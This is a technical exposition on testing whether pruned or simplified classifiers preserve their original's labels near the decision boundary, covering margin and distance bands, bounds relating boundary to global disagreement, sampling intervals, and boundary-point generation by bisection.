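A test of simplified models should still include the middle of the 51–49 box, because a pruned copy that loses a few trees could easily flip the label throughout the box. By the margin lemma, a change in the scores can flip the label of an input with a small margin, however far the input is from the boundary. Distance measures how much the input must change before *f* gives another label, while the margin measures how much the scores must change. Comparing *f* with *g* changes the model and keeps the input fixed, so the margin is more relevant than distance, provided the cutoff suits the scale of the scores.

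### Confident images next to the boundary

The mismatch between confidence and distance to the boundary is most striking in image classifiers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. By searching for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, they found a version of every test image that the network mislabels. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about unaltered images of this kind.

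Much smaller changes are often enough. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limited the sum of all changes to a CIFAR-10 image to 4. Spread evenly, that is about a third of one brightness step (1/255) per value. The most successful searches changed the labels of 96% and 97% of the images that two standard networks had classified correctly. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20 on much larger images, the figures were 90% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 76% for the transformer ViT-B/16. The least successful search reached only 63.5% on ViT-B/16. Since a search can miss images whose labels could be changed within the limit, these figures are minimum shares of the data in the band.

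A large margin can vanish so quickly because small changes to many values add up. Suppose the margin depends linearly on 3,072 values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every value moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the margin falls by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6 logits. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the margin typically moves by only 0.17. Salvatore and colleagues propose a related geometric explanation, in which the region a network confidently assigns to a class extends in nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions, so almost any image lies close to it.

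For their network, an ℓ∞ band of width 8/255 contains at least 94.78% of the test images. Disagreement inside such a band nearly equals global disagreement, so restricting the measurement to the band changes little. A much smaller τ could again separate near images from far ones, but it would have to be chosen from the measured distances rather than set to a conventional value like 8/255.

A margin band is still selective in this situation, and it picks out images that are close to a label change under ordinary disturbances. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that under mild changes to images, the size of the logit shift was almost unrelated to the margin, with a correlation of −0.02 in convolutional networks. Most of the images whose labels changed therefore had small margins.

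Comparing margins between networks would be misleading, though. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are typically 60–70% confident on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, much less than standard networks, although the robust networks' boundaries are farther from the data.

### A fixed cutoff or a fixed share

A fixed κ doesn't correspond to the same distance in different networks, even when all of them are robust. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit cutoff needed to capture 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary was 1.42 for one network and 11.04 for another. A band with κ = 2 would be wider than necessary for the first network and would miss many nearby images for the second.

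A fixed share avoids an empty band and makes the number of test inputs predictable, but its cutoff depends on the data. Lee and colleagues used the lowest 20% for a language model on two text datasets and for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 logits in one such test and 8 in another. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 means that *f* gives its predicted label a probability of 62%, while a margin of 8 means 99.97%. The second band would include decisions that are not close, so a lower disagreement rate there would not show that the second simplified model was a better copy of its original.

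A percentile cutoff can move even when *f* stays the same. If a test set has 1,000 inputs, all with margins below 5, a band defined as the lowest 20% contains 200 of them. Adding 4,000 inputs with margins above 5 expands the band to 1,000 inputs, the entire original test set. A fixed κ would have kept the original 200.

This makes no difference when comparing several simplified copies of one *f* on one dataset, because a fixed share gives them all the same band. Comparisons across datasets or original models need to report the cutoff, the unit of the margin, and the share of inputs in the band alongside the percentage of disagreement.

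## Disagreement inside the band and what it implies

For a given band, boundary disagreement is a conditional probability. With the distance band $\mathcal{N}_\tau$ around *f*'s boundary and inputs drawn from a distribution *D*, it is

$$d_{\text{in}}(\tau) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{y}_g(x) \ne \hat{y}_f(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{N}_\tau\right]$$

In a sample, the disagreement rate inside the band, $d_{\text{in}}(\tau)$, is the number of flips in the band divided by the number of inputs there. Lee and colleagues say a simplified model has (ε, τ) boundary-aware semantic fidelity if $d_{\text{in}}(\tau) \le \varepsilon$. Here ε is the highest disagreement rate the tester will accept, not the score error in the margin lemma. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their experiments.

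A model that passes cannot differ much from *f* on other label-based measures within the band. Its accuracy there differs from *f*'s by at most the disagreement rate, which is no more than ε. Lee and colleagues extend this to the confusion matrix, which shows how often each true label occurs with each predicted label. Each disagreement moves one input from one cell to another, so the absolute changes in the cells' shares add up to at most 2ε.

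### A slightly shifted threshold

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread uniformly between −5 and 5. The classifier *f* assigns class A below 0 and class B above, while *g* switches at 0.1. They disagree only between 0 and 0.1, which is 1% of the inputs, so global agreement is 99%.

The band runs from −τ to τ. If τ is at least 0.1, the band contains every flip, and boundary disagreement is 0.1/(2τ). If τ is smaller, *g* labels the whole band A and disagrees with the classifier on the right half, so boundary disagreement is one half however narrow the band is.

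By comparison, a useless *g* that labels every input A disagrees with *f* on half of all inputs and on half of every band.

| Band width τ | Share of inputs in the band | Shifted *g* | Constant *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |

At widths of 0.1 or less, the test can't distinguish a slightly shifted model from one that ignores its input. The same happens with any two-class *f* whose inputs are equally common on both sides of the boundary, because a *g* that switches anywhere else gives a constant output close enough to that boundary. Narrowing the band makes the test more sensitive to small shifts only until the band is as narrow as the shift.

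Plotting boundary disagreement against the width τ distinguishes the two models. The constant model's curve is flat, while the shifted model's curve starts to fall at τ = 0.1, the size of the shift. Measuring at a single width doesn't show this difference, and the choice of width can determine whether a model passes. With ε = 0.1, the shifted model passes at τ = 0.5 and fails at τ = 0.4.

Researchers in image segmentation, where a program assigns every pixel to a class of object, have long drawn such curves. *Efficient Inference in Fully Connected CRFs with Gaussian Edge Potentials* (2012) plots the share of misclassified pixels within a band around the true outlines of objects, for bands of different widths. The standard labels often left pixels near the outlines blank, so the researchers first labelled 94 images by hand, spending about half an hour on each. Their method made fewer errors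 than earlier methods at every width, so its advantage did not depend on which width they chose.

Comparing a surrogate with a constant model also helps at a single width. Burger defines a surrogate's skill as one minus the ratio of its error to the error of a reference predictor. A skill of one means an exact match with *f*, and zero means no improvement on the reference. If the error is the rate of flips and the reference is the constant *g*, the shifted model's skill is 1 − 0.1/τ for widths of at least 0.1. It is 0.9 at τ = 1 and falls to 0 at τ = 0.1. The reference error has to be recalculated for each problem, because a constant model's error is not always one half. With ten equally common classes in the band, a constant *g* would disagree with *f* on 90% of the inputs, so a rate of 50% would be an improvement.

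Burger applied the score to the probability errors of the local surrogates described earlier. The reference prediction was always the network's average probability over the inputs used to fit the surrogate. The surrogates' mean skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained input, so near the boundary they were only modestly better than this constant reference.

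### The Boundary Preservation Theorem

Lee and colleagues' Boundary Preservation Theorem connects disagreement in the band to disagreement over all inputs. If boundary disagreement is at most ε and off-boundary disagreement is *r*, then

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le \varepsilon + r$$

The proof uses the weighted sum of flips inside and outside the band. The first term is the boundary disagreement times β, the band's share of inputs. This term is at most ε because β is at most 1. The second term is *r*.

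Keeping β in the first term gives a tighter limit:

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le \beta\varepsilon + r$$

For the shifted model at τ = 0.2, boundary disagreement is 25%, the band contains 4% of inputs, and *r* is zero. The theorem gives an upper bound of 25% on global disagreement, while the tighter form gives 1%, which is the exact value.

Lee and colleagues introduce the theorem by saying that two models behave almost identically overall if they agree in a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the boundary. This is true only if *r* is small, which the theorem assumes rather than derives.

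Suppose *g* matches *f* up to 4 but then returns to class A, so it disagrees with *f* on every input between 4 and 5. For any band narrower than 4, boundary disagreement is 0, yet global agreement is only 90%. The theorem still holds, since its limit is 0 + 10%, but the whole 10% comes from *r*. Narrowing the band doesn't help, because it leaves more inputs outside.

The theorem also doesn't save any work if *r* has to be measured, because anyone who runs both models on a sample of all inputs can count the global disagreement directly. It is useful when a limit on *r* is known without measuring it. For example, the margin lemma gives a limit if the two models' scores are known to differ by no more than a fixed amount on every input.

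Formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a region, can supply another. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) propose verifying that two networks give the same label wherever the original network is sufficiently confident. Suppose the proof covers every input in the region to which *f* gives a top-class probability of at least *c*. Any remaining flip there has a top probability below *c*, and its probability margin can't exceed its top probability. All the flips in the verified region therefore lie in the margin band with κ = *c*, and *r* is zero there, but a high *c* makes the band wide.

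### When agreement spreads outward

Agreement in the band also guarantees agreement outside it if three conditions hold. Every input outside the band must be connected to the band by a continuous path through the input space. *g*'s label must not change anywhere at a distance of τ or more from *f*'s boundary. The two models must also agree everywhere on the band's outer edge, where the distance is exactly τ.

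A path that starts at any input outside the band and stops when it first reaches the edge stays at least τ from *f*'s boundary, so *f*'s label doesn't change along it. By assumption, *g*'s label doesn't change either. The two labels match at the edge, so they also match at the starting point. This makes *r* zero, so global disagreement is β times the boundary disagreement.

The examples so far show what goes wrong when a condition fails. The model that flips above 4 changes its label outside the band. The constant model never changes its label, but it disagrees with *f* at the band's right edge. If the inputs also included a separate stretch from 10 to 12, *g* could be wrong on all of it without changing its label anywhere nearby, because no path would connect that stretch to the band. Categorical data raise the same problem, because there is no continuous path between, for example, a home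 loan and a car loan.

A low rate of boundary disagreement does not show that the models agree at the band's edge. Suppose *g* matches *f* up to 0.99 and labels everything above that A. With τ = 1, the models disagree inside the band only between 0.99 and 1, so boundary disagreement is 0.5%. *g* also doesn't change its label outside the band. But the disagreement that starts at 0.99 continues to 5, so the models disagree on 40.1% of all inputs.

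With one input variable, the edge is two points, which are easy to check, but with thousands of variables it is a vast surface, and a finite sample can miss the part where the models disagree. Proving agreement on every input directly is also hard. Teuber and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it, but no known method can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case.

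### A band around one boundary or both

Because the band surrounds only *f*'s boundary, swapping the two models can change the measured disagreement. For example, with τ = 0.5 and the *g* that flips *f*'s label for every input above 4, the band around *f*'s boundary runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and contains no flips. If *g* is the reference instead, the band also covers 3.5 to 4.5, around *g*'s extra label change. The flips between 4 and 4.5 then make up a quarter of the band, so the disagreement is 25% instead of 0.

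Measures of image segmentation have the same asymmetry. A mask is the set of pixels that a person or program assigns to an object. The usual score for a predicted mask is its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one, which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, point out that this score is less sensitive to boundary errors on large objects. When an object doubles in width and height, its area quadruples but its outline doubles in length. In one example, two people each outlined a fridge and a wing, and their outlines differed by similar amounts along the edges of both objects. The IoU between the two people's masks was 0.97 for the fridge, which was more than 100 times larger in area, and 0.81 for the wing.

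An older remedy, Trimap IoU, counts only pixels in a band around the true outline, so it misses errors farther away. It also favours predicted masks that are too large, because once a mask covers the whole band, enlarging it further does not lower the score. This resembles the constant-model problem, since such a mask no longer marks where the object ends.

Cheng and colleagues use the outlines of both masks instead. Let $S_{\text{true}}$ be the strip of pixels that belong to the true mask and lie within distance *d* of its outline, and let $S_{\text{pred}}$ be the matching strip of the predicted mask. Their measure is the IoU of the two strips:

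$$\text{Boundary IoU} = \frac{|S_{\text{true}} \cap S_{\text{pred}}|}{|S_{\text{true}} \cup S_{\text{pred}}|}$$

Exchanging the masks leaves the result unchanged, and the fridge's score falls to 0.87 while the wing's stays at 0.81.

Agreement between human annotators can also guide the choice of width. People who outline the same object don't draw exactly the same line, so a very narrow strip lowers the score for differences that have no right answer. Cheng and colleagues set *d* to 2% of the image's diagonal, about 15 pixels on average, because at that width the median score between two expert annotators was above 0.9. For classifiers, one could similarly train *f* twice from different random starting points and look for a width at which the two versions mostly agree.

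The corresponding band for classifiers contains every input within τ of either model's boundary. For the *g* that flips above 4, this two-sided band gives 25% at τ = 0.5, whichever model is the reference. If the input space is connected and the models agree somewhere, the band includes part of every region of disagreement. This is because at least one model changes its label on any path from an input where the models agree to one where they disagree, so the path crosses one of the two boundaries.

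But the two-sided band may not reach the middle of such a region. In the example, the flips between 4.5 and 5 remain outside it, and *r* is 5%. Boundary IoU can miss interior errors in a similar way. If the true mask is a disc and the prediction is a ring of width *d* with the same outer edge, the two strips are identical and the score is perfect, although the prediction is missing the middle of the object. Cheng and colleagues suggest taking the lower of Boundary IoU and ordinary IoU, which catches predictions that get the outline right but miss the interior. This changes the score in only 0.1% of their cases. For classifiers, reporting *r* alongside boundary disagreement similarly catches errors outside the band.

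A two-sided band also makes it harder to compare several simplified models, because each *g* has its own band. For the shifted model at τ = 0.5, adding the band around *g*'s boundary lowers the disagreement rate from 10% to 9.1% only because it adds more inputs on which *f* and *g* agree. The one-sided band is better for ranking several simplified models of the same *f*, since it tests them all on the same inputs, while the two-sided band is better for finding label changes that *g* has introduced.

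### Rates and worst cases

Boundary disagreement measures how often flips occur, whereas some tests check whether any flip exists. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial disagreement example as an input on which teacher and student agree, although they disagree on some altered version within a chosen distance *a*. Its measure, distillation agreement, is the share of inputs for which the two models agree on both the input and every altered version within that distance.

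In the shifted-threshold example, an input counts against *g* if it is a flip or lies within *a* of one. With *a* = 1, these inputs run from −1 to 1.1 and make up 21% of the total, so distillation agreement is 79%. Boundary disagreement at τ = 1 is only 5%. If the shift shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0001, boundary disagreement drops to 0.005%, but distillation agreement rises only to about 80%, because even one flip counts against every input within *a* of it.

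The two measures also respond differently to distance. Widening the band eventually lowers the share of flips, because it adds inputs on which the models agree. A larger *a* gives the search more room, so it can lower distillation agreement but never raise it.

Lamb and colleagues tested students of a network trained to resist small changes to images of handwritten digits. As the largest allowed change to each pixel rose from 0.025 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured agreement with the teacher fell from 96.3% to 68.7% for a student produced by ordinary distillation. It fell only from 97.3% to 91.1% for a student trained on images altered to make its probabilities differ as much as possible from the teacher's. The true figures may be lower, because the search for altered images can miss some that cause disagreement.

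If the models agree on an input but disagree on an altered version within *a* of it, at least one model's label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two. As long as that line stays within the input space, the original input is within *a* of that model's boundary. Every such adversarial disagreement example therefore lies in the two-sided band of width *a*. A band around *f* alone can miss some of them, such as the input 3.9 when *g* flips everything above 4.

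A worst-case test that must hold for every input also fails to distinguish networks that deviate rarely from those that deviate often. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of two compressed networks that both fail the test, although one deviates from the original by more than the permitted amount on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%. The paper proposes certifying instead that the outputs stay within the permitted difference on at least a stated share of inputs. This share is measured by volume of the input space, so it may not match how often such inputs occur in practice.

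One can also measure the disagreement rate around a single input. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network with a version that a compiler has optimised for particular hardware. It samples uniformly within a fixed distance of a chosen input and tests whether the probability that the two labels differ is below a threshold. In the shifted-threshold example, with a distance of 0.5, this probability is 10% around the input 0.5 and zero around the input 3. The result depends heavily on the chosen input, and around most inputs a small enough neighbourhood contains no boundary. Passing the test is evidence only about that neighbourhood, and the labels may still differ at a few points within it.

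## Estimating boundary disagreement from samples

Boundary disagreement is a proportion, so a random sample estimates it much as a poll estimates a vote share. The difference is that only inputs in the band count, and they may be a small part of the sample. For a margin band, the procedure is:

1. Fix the cutoff κ and the failure probability α, which is the chance that the final interval misses the true rate. Draw *N* inputs independently from the distribution *D*.
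2. Run *f* on all *N* inputs and compute each one's margin.
3. Keep the *n* inputs whose margin is at most κ.
4. Run *g* on those *n* inputs and count the flips, *u*.
5. Report *u*/*n* with an interval based on *n*.

Estimating boundary disagreement requires running *g* only on the inputs in the band. Also running *g* on a few hundred randomly chosen inputs outside the band gives an estimate of *r*, the off-boundary disagreement.

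### The Hoeffding interval

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the *i*-th input in the band is a flip and 0 otherwise, let *p* be the true boundary disagreement, and let $\bar{X} = u/n$. For any positive number *s*, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\bar{X} - p \ge t] \le e^{-snt}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s(X_i-p)}\right] \le e^{-snt + ns^2/8}$$

The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, by which each expectation is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when the variable stays within an interval of length one. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. An error of *t* in the other direction has the same limit, so the two together have probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to α and solving for *t* gives the half-width of the interval:

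$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With α = 0.05, this is about 1.36 divided by the square root of *n*.

The sample size in this formula is *n*, the number of inputs in the band, not *N*, the number drawn. Suppose a bank draws 10,000 loan applications, 200 fall in the band, and *g* disagrees with the classifier on 30 of those. The estimate is 15%, with a 95% interval from 5.4% to 24.6%. Using 10,000 in the formula would give an interval from 13.6% to 16.4%, which is too narrow because the 9,800 applications outside the band provide no information about disagreement inside it.

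The number of sampled inputs that fall in the band is random, but the usual bound still applies. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, where the aim is to limit the error rate among the inputs they answer. Once we fix how many inputs pass the filter, those inputs are independent draws from the filtered distribution, so the bound applies with that number as the sample size. Since it holds for every possible number, it also holds on average over them. The same argument applies when the filter keeps low-margin inputs and we count disagreements with *f* instead of errors.

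A 95% interval of ±0.02 requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 4{,}611$$

An interval of ±0.02 requires about 4,600 inputs from the band. If the band holds 2% of inputs, collecting them takes about 230,000 draws, and *f* has to run on every draw. Halving the interval to ±0.01 quadruples both numbers. Narrowing the band from 2% to 1% of inputs doubles the number of draws but doesn't change how many inputs are needed from the band.

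### Exact intervals and zero flips

The Hoeffding interval has the same width whatever the flip rate, which makes it wasteful when flips are rare. The number of flips among *n* independent inputs follows a binomial distribution, and we can use that distribution directly. The exact upper limit is the rate *b* that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{u}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \alpha$$

At this rate, a sample would contain *u* or fewer flips with probability α, and at any higher rate that would be less likely. A two-sided interval uses α/2 for the upper limit and finds the lower limit in the same way from the other tail. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the one-sided version because it is the tightest possible limit in this setting, while formulas such as Hoeffding's approximate it with a larger value.

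| Flips among 1,000 band inputs | Exact 95% interval | Hoeffding 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0% to 4.3% |
| 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 500 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 45.7% to 54.3% |

When the flip rate is near 5%, about 500 inputs in the band give an exact interval of roughly ±0.02. If 2% of draws fall in the band, collecting those inputs takes 25,000 draws instead of 230,000. The reduction is smaller when the flip rate is near 50%, because about 2,450 inputs are needed.

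With no flips at all, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \alpha$, so

$$b = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

For α = 0.05 this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 300 inputs in the band flips, we can therefore be 95% confident that boundary disagreement is below about 1%. The one-sided Hoeffding limit for the same result is 7.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take almost 15,000 inputs without a flip. The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors fails here because the estimated standard error is zero, which shrinks the interval to a single point.

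Both intervals assume independent draws. Twenty frames from one video, or twenty near-copies of one loan application, provide much less information than twenty independent inputs.

### Repairing the local-to-global theorem

These intervals apply to the margin band, whereas the original definition of boundary disagreement used the distance band. Lee and colleagues try to connect the two with a local-to-global theorem. Write $\hat{d}_\kappa$ for the flip rate among sampled inputs with a margin of at most κ, and |*S*| for the size of the whole sample. As printed, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − α,

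$$\left|d_{\text{in}}(\tau) - \hat{d}_\kappa\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2|S|}}$$

The denominator in the interval's formula should contain the number of inputs in the band. Lee and colleagues define $\hat{d}_\kappa$ as an average over the band, but in the proof they describe it as an average over all of *S*. The printed interval is too narrow by a factor of 2.2 when the band contains 20% of the sample, and by a factor of 7 when it contains 2%.

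Their reported corrections don't contain this mistake. For decomposed versions of a language model on two text datasets, DBPedia-14 and AG News, the corrections are 0.0115 and 0.0348 at α = 0.05. Solving the Hoeffding formula for the sample size gives about 14,000 and 1,520. These match the lowest-margin 20% of the standard test sets, which have 70,000 and 7,600 texts. Using the full test-set sizes would have given corrections of 0.0051 and 0.0156. Lee and colleagues apparently computed their corrections from the band counts and misprinted the formula.

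The other error is more serious, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The left-hand side compares a rate in the distance band with an estimate from the margin band, and these can contain different inputs. Let *P*(𝒩) and *P*(ℳ) be the shares of inputs in the distance band and the margin band, and let *P*(𝒩∩ℳ) be the share in both. The true flip rates in the two bands can differ by as much as

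$$1 - \frac{P(\mathcal{N}\cap\mathcal{M})}{\max\{P(\mathcal{N}),\,P(\mathcal{M})\}}$$

This is because restricting *D* to a band divides the probability of each input in it by the band's share, *P*(𝒩) or *P*(ℳ). An input in both bands therefore has two restricted probabilities, and the smaller is its original probability divided by max{*P*(𝒩), *P*(ℳ)}. Summing these smaller values over the overlap shows that the two restricted distributions have *P*(𝒩∩ℳ)/max{*P*(𝒩), *P*(ℳ)} of their probability in common. That part contributes equally to both flip rates, so the rates can differ only through the rest.

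The corrected theorem adds this term to the sampling error:

$$\left|d_{\text{in}}(\tau) - \hat{d}_\kappa\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} + 1 - \frac{P(\mathcal{N}\cap\mathcal{M})}{\max\{P(\mathcal{N}),\,P(\mathcal{M})\}}$$

If each band holds 10% of inputs and 8% of inputs lie in both, the extra term is 0.2. A flip rate of 5% in the margin band is then compatible with any rate up to 25% in the distance band, however large the sample. The rates differ by the full 0.2 if *g* flips exactly the inputs that lie in the margin band but outside the distance band, which gives 20% in the margin band and 0% in the distance band.

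When the margin band contains the whole distance band, a different limit is often tighter. Every flip in the distance band is also a flip in the margin band, so the flip rate in the distance band is at most *P*(ℳ)/*P*(𝒩) times the rate in the margin band. If the margin band is twice as large as the distance band and has a 5% flip rate, the distance band's rate can't exceed 10%, while the general formula gives a limit of 55%.

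Either limit requires knowing which inputs are in the distance band, and this requirement led people to use margins. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, show how hard it is to find out. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes and looked for the closest boundary point to each image. The search has many local solutions, so none of the algorithms they used could guarantee finding the closest point. The algorithms almost always found the same point, but for fewer than 5% of images, some found a closer point than others.

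Estimates that required less computation were less accurate. The first-order formula, which divides the margin by its slope, underestimated distances below 0.01 by a factor of about two and some larger ones by a factor of twenty or more. A tester who used it to select the distance band would include many images that are far from the boundary. Moving along the slope until the label changed gave distances that averaged only 1.06 times the shortest ones found. But for 7% of the images, this path left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

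The simplest fix is to drop τ from the conclusion and report the flip rate among inputs with a margin of at most κ. The ordinary interval then needs no extra term. This loses little, because the margin is the more relevant quantity when the model changes and the input stays fixed.

### Choosing the cutoff from the same sample

A cutoff set at the lowest 20% of margins, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments, depends on the sample. The interval survives this, because the choice uses only *f*'s margins and ignores where *g* flips. Given the cutoff, the inputs below it are still independent draws from all inputs with margins below that value. (The one input that sets the cutoff is an exception, but it hardly matters in a band of hundreds.)

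The sample determines the band's share of all inputs only approximately. With 7,600 draws, the band below the sample's 20% cutoff will hold between about 19.1% and 20.9% of the distribution in 95% of cases. If the target is the true lowest 20%, the formula for differing bands applies again, with one band inside the other. At the lower end of that range, it allows a difference of 1 − 0.191/0.2, or 4.5 percentage points. The usual effect is much smaller, because reaching that limit would take an extreme pattern, such as *g* flipping every input between the two cutoffs and no others.

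If a tester tries twenty widths κ and, after seeing the flips, reports the one with the lowest rate, the choice partly reflects luck, and a 95% interval at that width will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. The standard remedy is to list the widths in advance and divide α by their number, which guarantees that all the intervals contain their true rates at once with probability at least 1 − α. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide their failure probability in the same way among the thresholds their search tries (13 for a sample of 5,000).

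Covering several widths at once widens the intervals only modestly, because α appears inside a logarithm. For twenty widths at α = 0.05, each Hoeffding interval becomes 35% wider. A tester can therefore use a single sample to plot boundary disagreement against band width, with valid intervals along the whole curve.

### Finding boundary points by bisection

If the band holds 2% of inputs, 98% of the runs of *f* are on inputs that are then discarded. Bisection can instead construct inputs near the boundary, starting from any two inputs that *f* labels differently. It labels their midpoint with *f*, discards whichever of the two inputs has the same label as the midpoint, and repeats with the midpoint and the remaining input.

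In the earlier example with one input variable, *f* changes from A to B at 0. The midpoint of the starting points, −3 and 2, is −0.5, which *f* labels A, so it replaces −3. The next midpoint is 0.75, which *f* labels B, so it replaces 2. Each step halves the interval, so after 20 steps it is about a millionth of its original length and still contains a change of label.

With more than two classes, the midpoint may belong to a third class. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, count this as a failure because they want points on the boundary between two chosen classes. When they paired random training images from two CIFAR-10 classes, the search succeeded only 12% of the time for one network and 14% for another. They then trained a network to alter each image just enough to change *f*'s label, altered the result again to change the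 label back, and bisected between the two altered images. This succeeded 71% and 74% of the time. A tester who will accept points on any boundary can continue after landing in a third class, since the midpoint's label then differs from the labels at both ends.

Lee and colleagues also begin with an altered image. They use the gradient to change an input until its label switches, then bisect back towards the boundary, because the first step may go well past it. In an example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, a standard gradient search with a distance limit of 0.5 changed an image's label at a distance of 0.494, although the nearest point on the boundary was only 0.178 away.

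### What a flip rate on generated points estimates

If bisection continues long enough, the flip rate on the resulting points becomes useless. *f* gives the two ends of the final interval different labels, but the ends are so close together that *g*'s boundary rarely passes between them. When it doesn't, *g* gives both ends the same label, so with two classes exactly one of them is a flip. The shifted model and the constant model therefore both score 50%, as they did in the narrowest bands.

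Keeping only one end of each pair can make the result worse. In the shifted example, *f* and *g* both label the left end A, so a test set of left ends has no flips. At the right end, *f* gives B and *g* still gives A, so every right end is a flip. The same two models can score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on which ends the tester keeps.

Stopping earlier, at a chosen margin, avoids this problem. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) does this to detect stolen classifiers. It generates 100 points near *f*'s boundary and checks how often a suspect model gives them the same labels as *f*. It avoids points on the boundary, where even a slightly modified copy of *f* may give different labels, and points far from it, where unrelated classifiers also agree with *f*. To generate a point, it changes an image until a new class has the highest logit by a set margin.

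They also tried three existing generators, tuning each one to distinguish copies of *f* from unrelated models. One copy was a CIFAR-10 network retrained after 7/16 of the filters in most of its layers were removed. It was 88% accurate, compared with 91% for the original.

| Generator | Agreement between the original and the pruned copy |
|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 77% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 71% |
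| Search for the smallest change | 70% |
| Many small steps, stopping once the label changes | 9% |

With 100 points, the Hoeffding interval is ±14 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 9% and 77%. The lowest figure comes from a generator that stops as soon as it crosses *f*'s boundary. Its points are like the right ends in the bisection example, where even a small shift of the boundary restores the old label. Each of the four percentages is a sound estimate of agreement on one generator's points, but none estimates agreement on natural photographs with small margins.

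Points from full bisection also differ from natural inputs in where they lie along the boundary. Suppose 95% of the natural inputs in the band are near one stretch of the boundary, where *g* flips 1% of them, and 5% are near another, where *g* flips 60%. Boundary disagreement is then about 4%. If half of the bisected lines end at the second stretch and the flip rates stay the same, the estimate from the generated points is 30.5%. How often lines end at a given stretch depends on the geometry and on how the tester pairs the inputs, which may have little to do with how often natural inputs occur there.

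Some lines also cross the boundary several times, and bisection finds only one of the crossings. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary saw multiple crossings more often between test images than between training images. They also found that 11% of the lines between correctly labelled ships left the region that the network labels as ship and came back. Bisection would miss these crossings because both ends of each line have the same label.

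The points may be unlike any input *f* will receive in use. Karimi and colleagues bisected between random photographs of clothing and got images of trousers and a pullover overlaid on each other. Tabular data has the same problem. Burger found that about 73% of census records perturbed with random noise violated physical constraints.

A tester could in principle correct for an unrepresentative generator by weighting each point by how likely it is under *D* relative to the generator, but for images neither probability is known. Even if they were known, the correction would be impossible for points exactly on the boundary, because *D* typically assigns the boundary zero probability and no weights on those points can represent the rest of the band.

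Generated points can also depend on one another, so counting every point can overstate the sample size. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) measure how much the teacher's and student's labels overlap on planes that each pass through three randomly chosen images, then average the result over 50 planes. Neighbouring points on a plane are far from independent, so the relevant sample size is closer to 50 than to the number of points tested. Similarly, Burger describes how much the scores vary by resampling the 50 explained inputs rather than the 4,500 perturbations around each one.

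The similarity score also depends on which images the planes pass through. One student that had learned from its teacher only on plain handwritten digits scored 0.93 on planes through plain digits but 0.67 on planes through coloured ones.

Generated points are better suited to finding flips and to training *g* than to estimating how often flips occur. Lee and colleagues use them for training. They split *f* into one smaller network per class by learning a mask that specifies which neurons each network keeps, and they add bisected points to the data used to fit the masks. Their estimator of boundary disagreement counts only sampled inputs with low margins, so the generated points can't distort it directly.

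Lee and colleagues' published algorithm uses the same sample *S* to fit the masks and to measure disagreement. Both the Hoeffding and the exact interval require *g* to be fixed before the test inputs are drawn. Otherwise the masks may fit the sampled inputs too closely, and the measured flip rate will tend to be too low. The reported corrections match the sizes of the standard test sets, so the intervals are valid if they fitted the masks to separate training texts. Anyone following the algorithm as printed needs a new sample to measure the final disagreement.

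## What tests on pruned, converted and quantised models found

Lee and colleagues measured boundary disagreement on classifiers that they had split into smaller component networks, one per class. Each component keeps half of *f*'s neurons or channels, along with their weights, and scores a single class. The combined model *g* picks the class with the highest score. They wanted components that engineers could reuse or verify separately, so the components also had to differ from one another.

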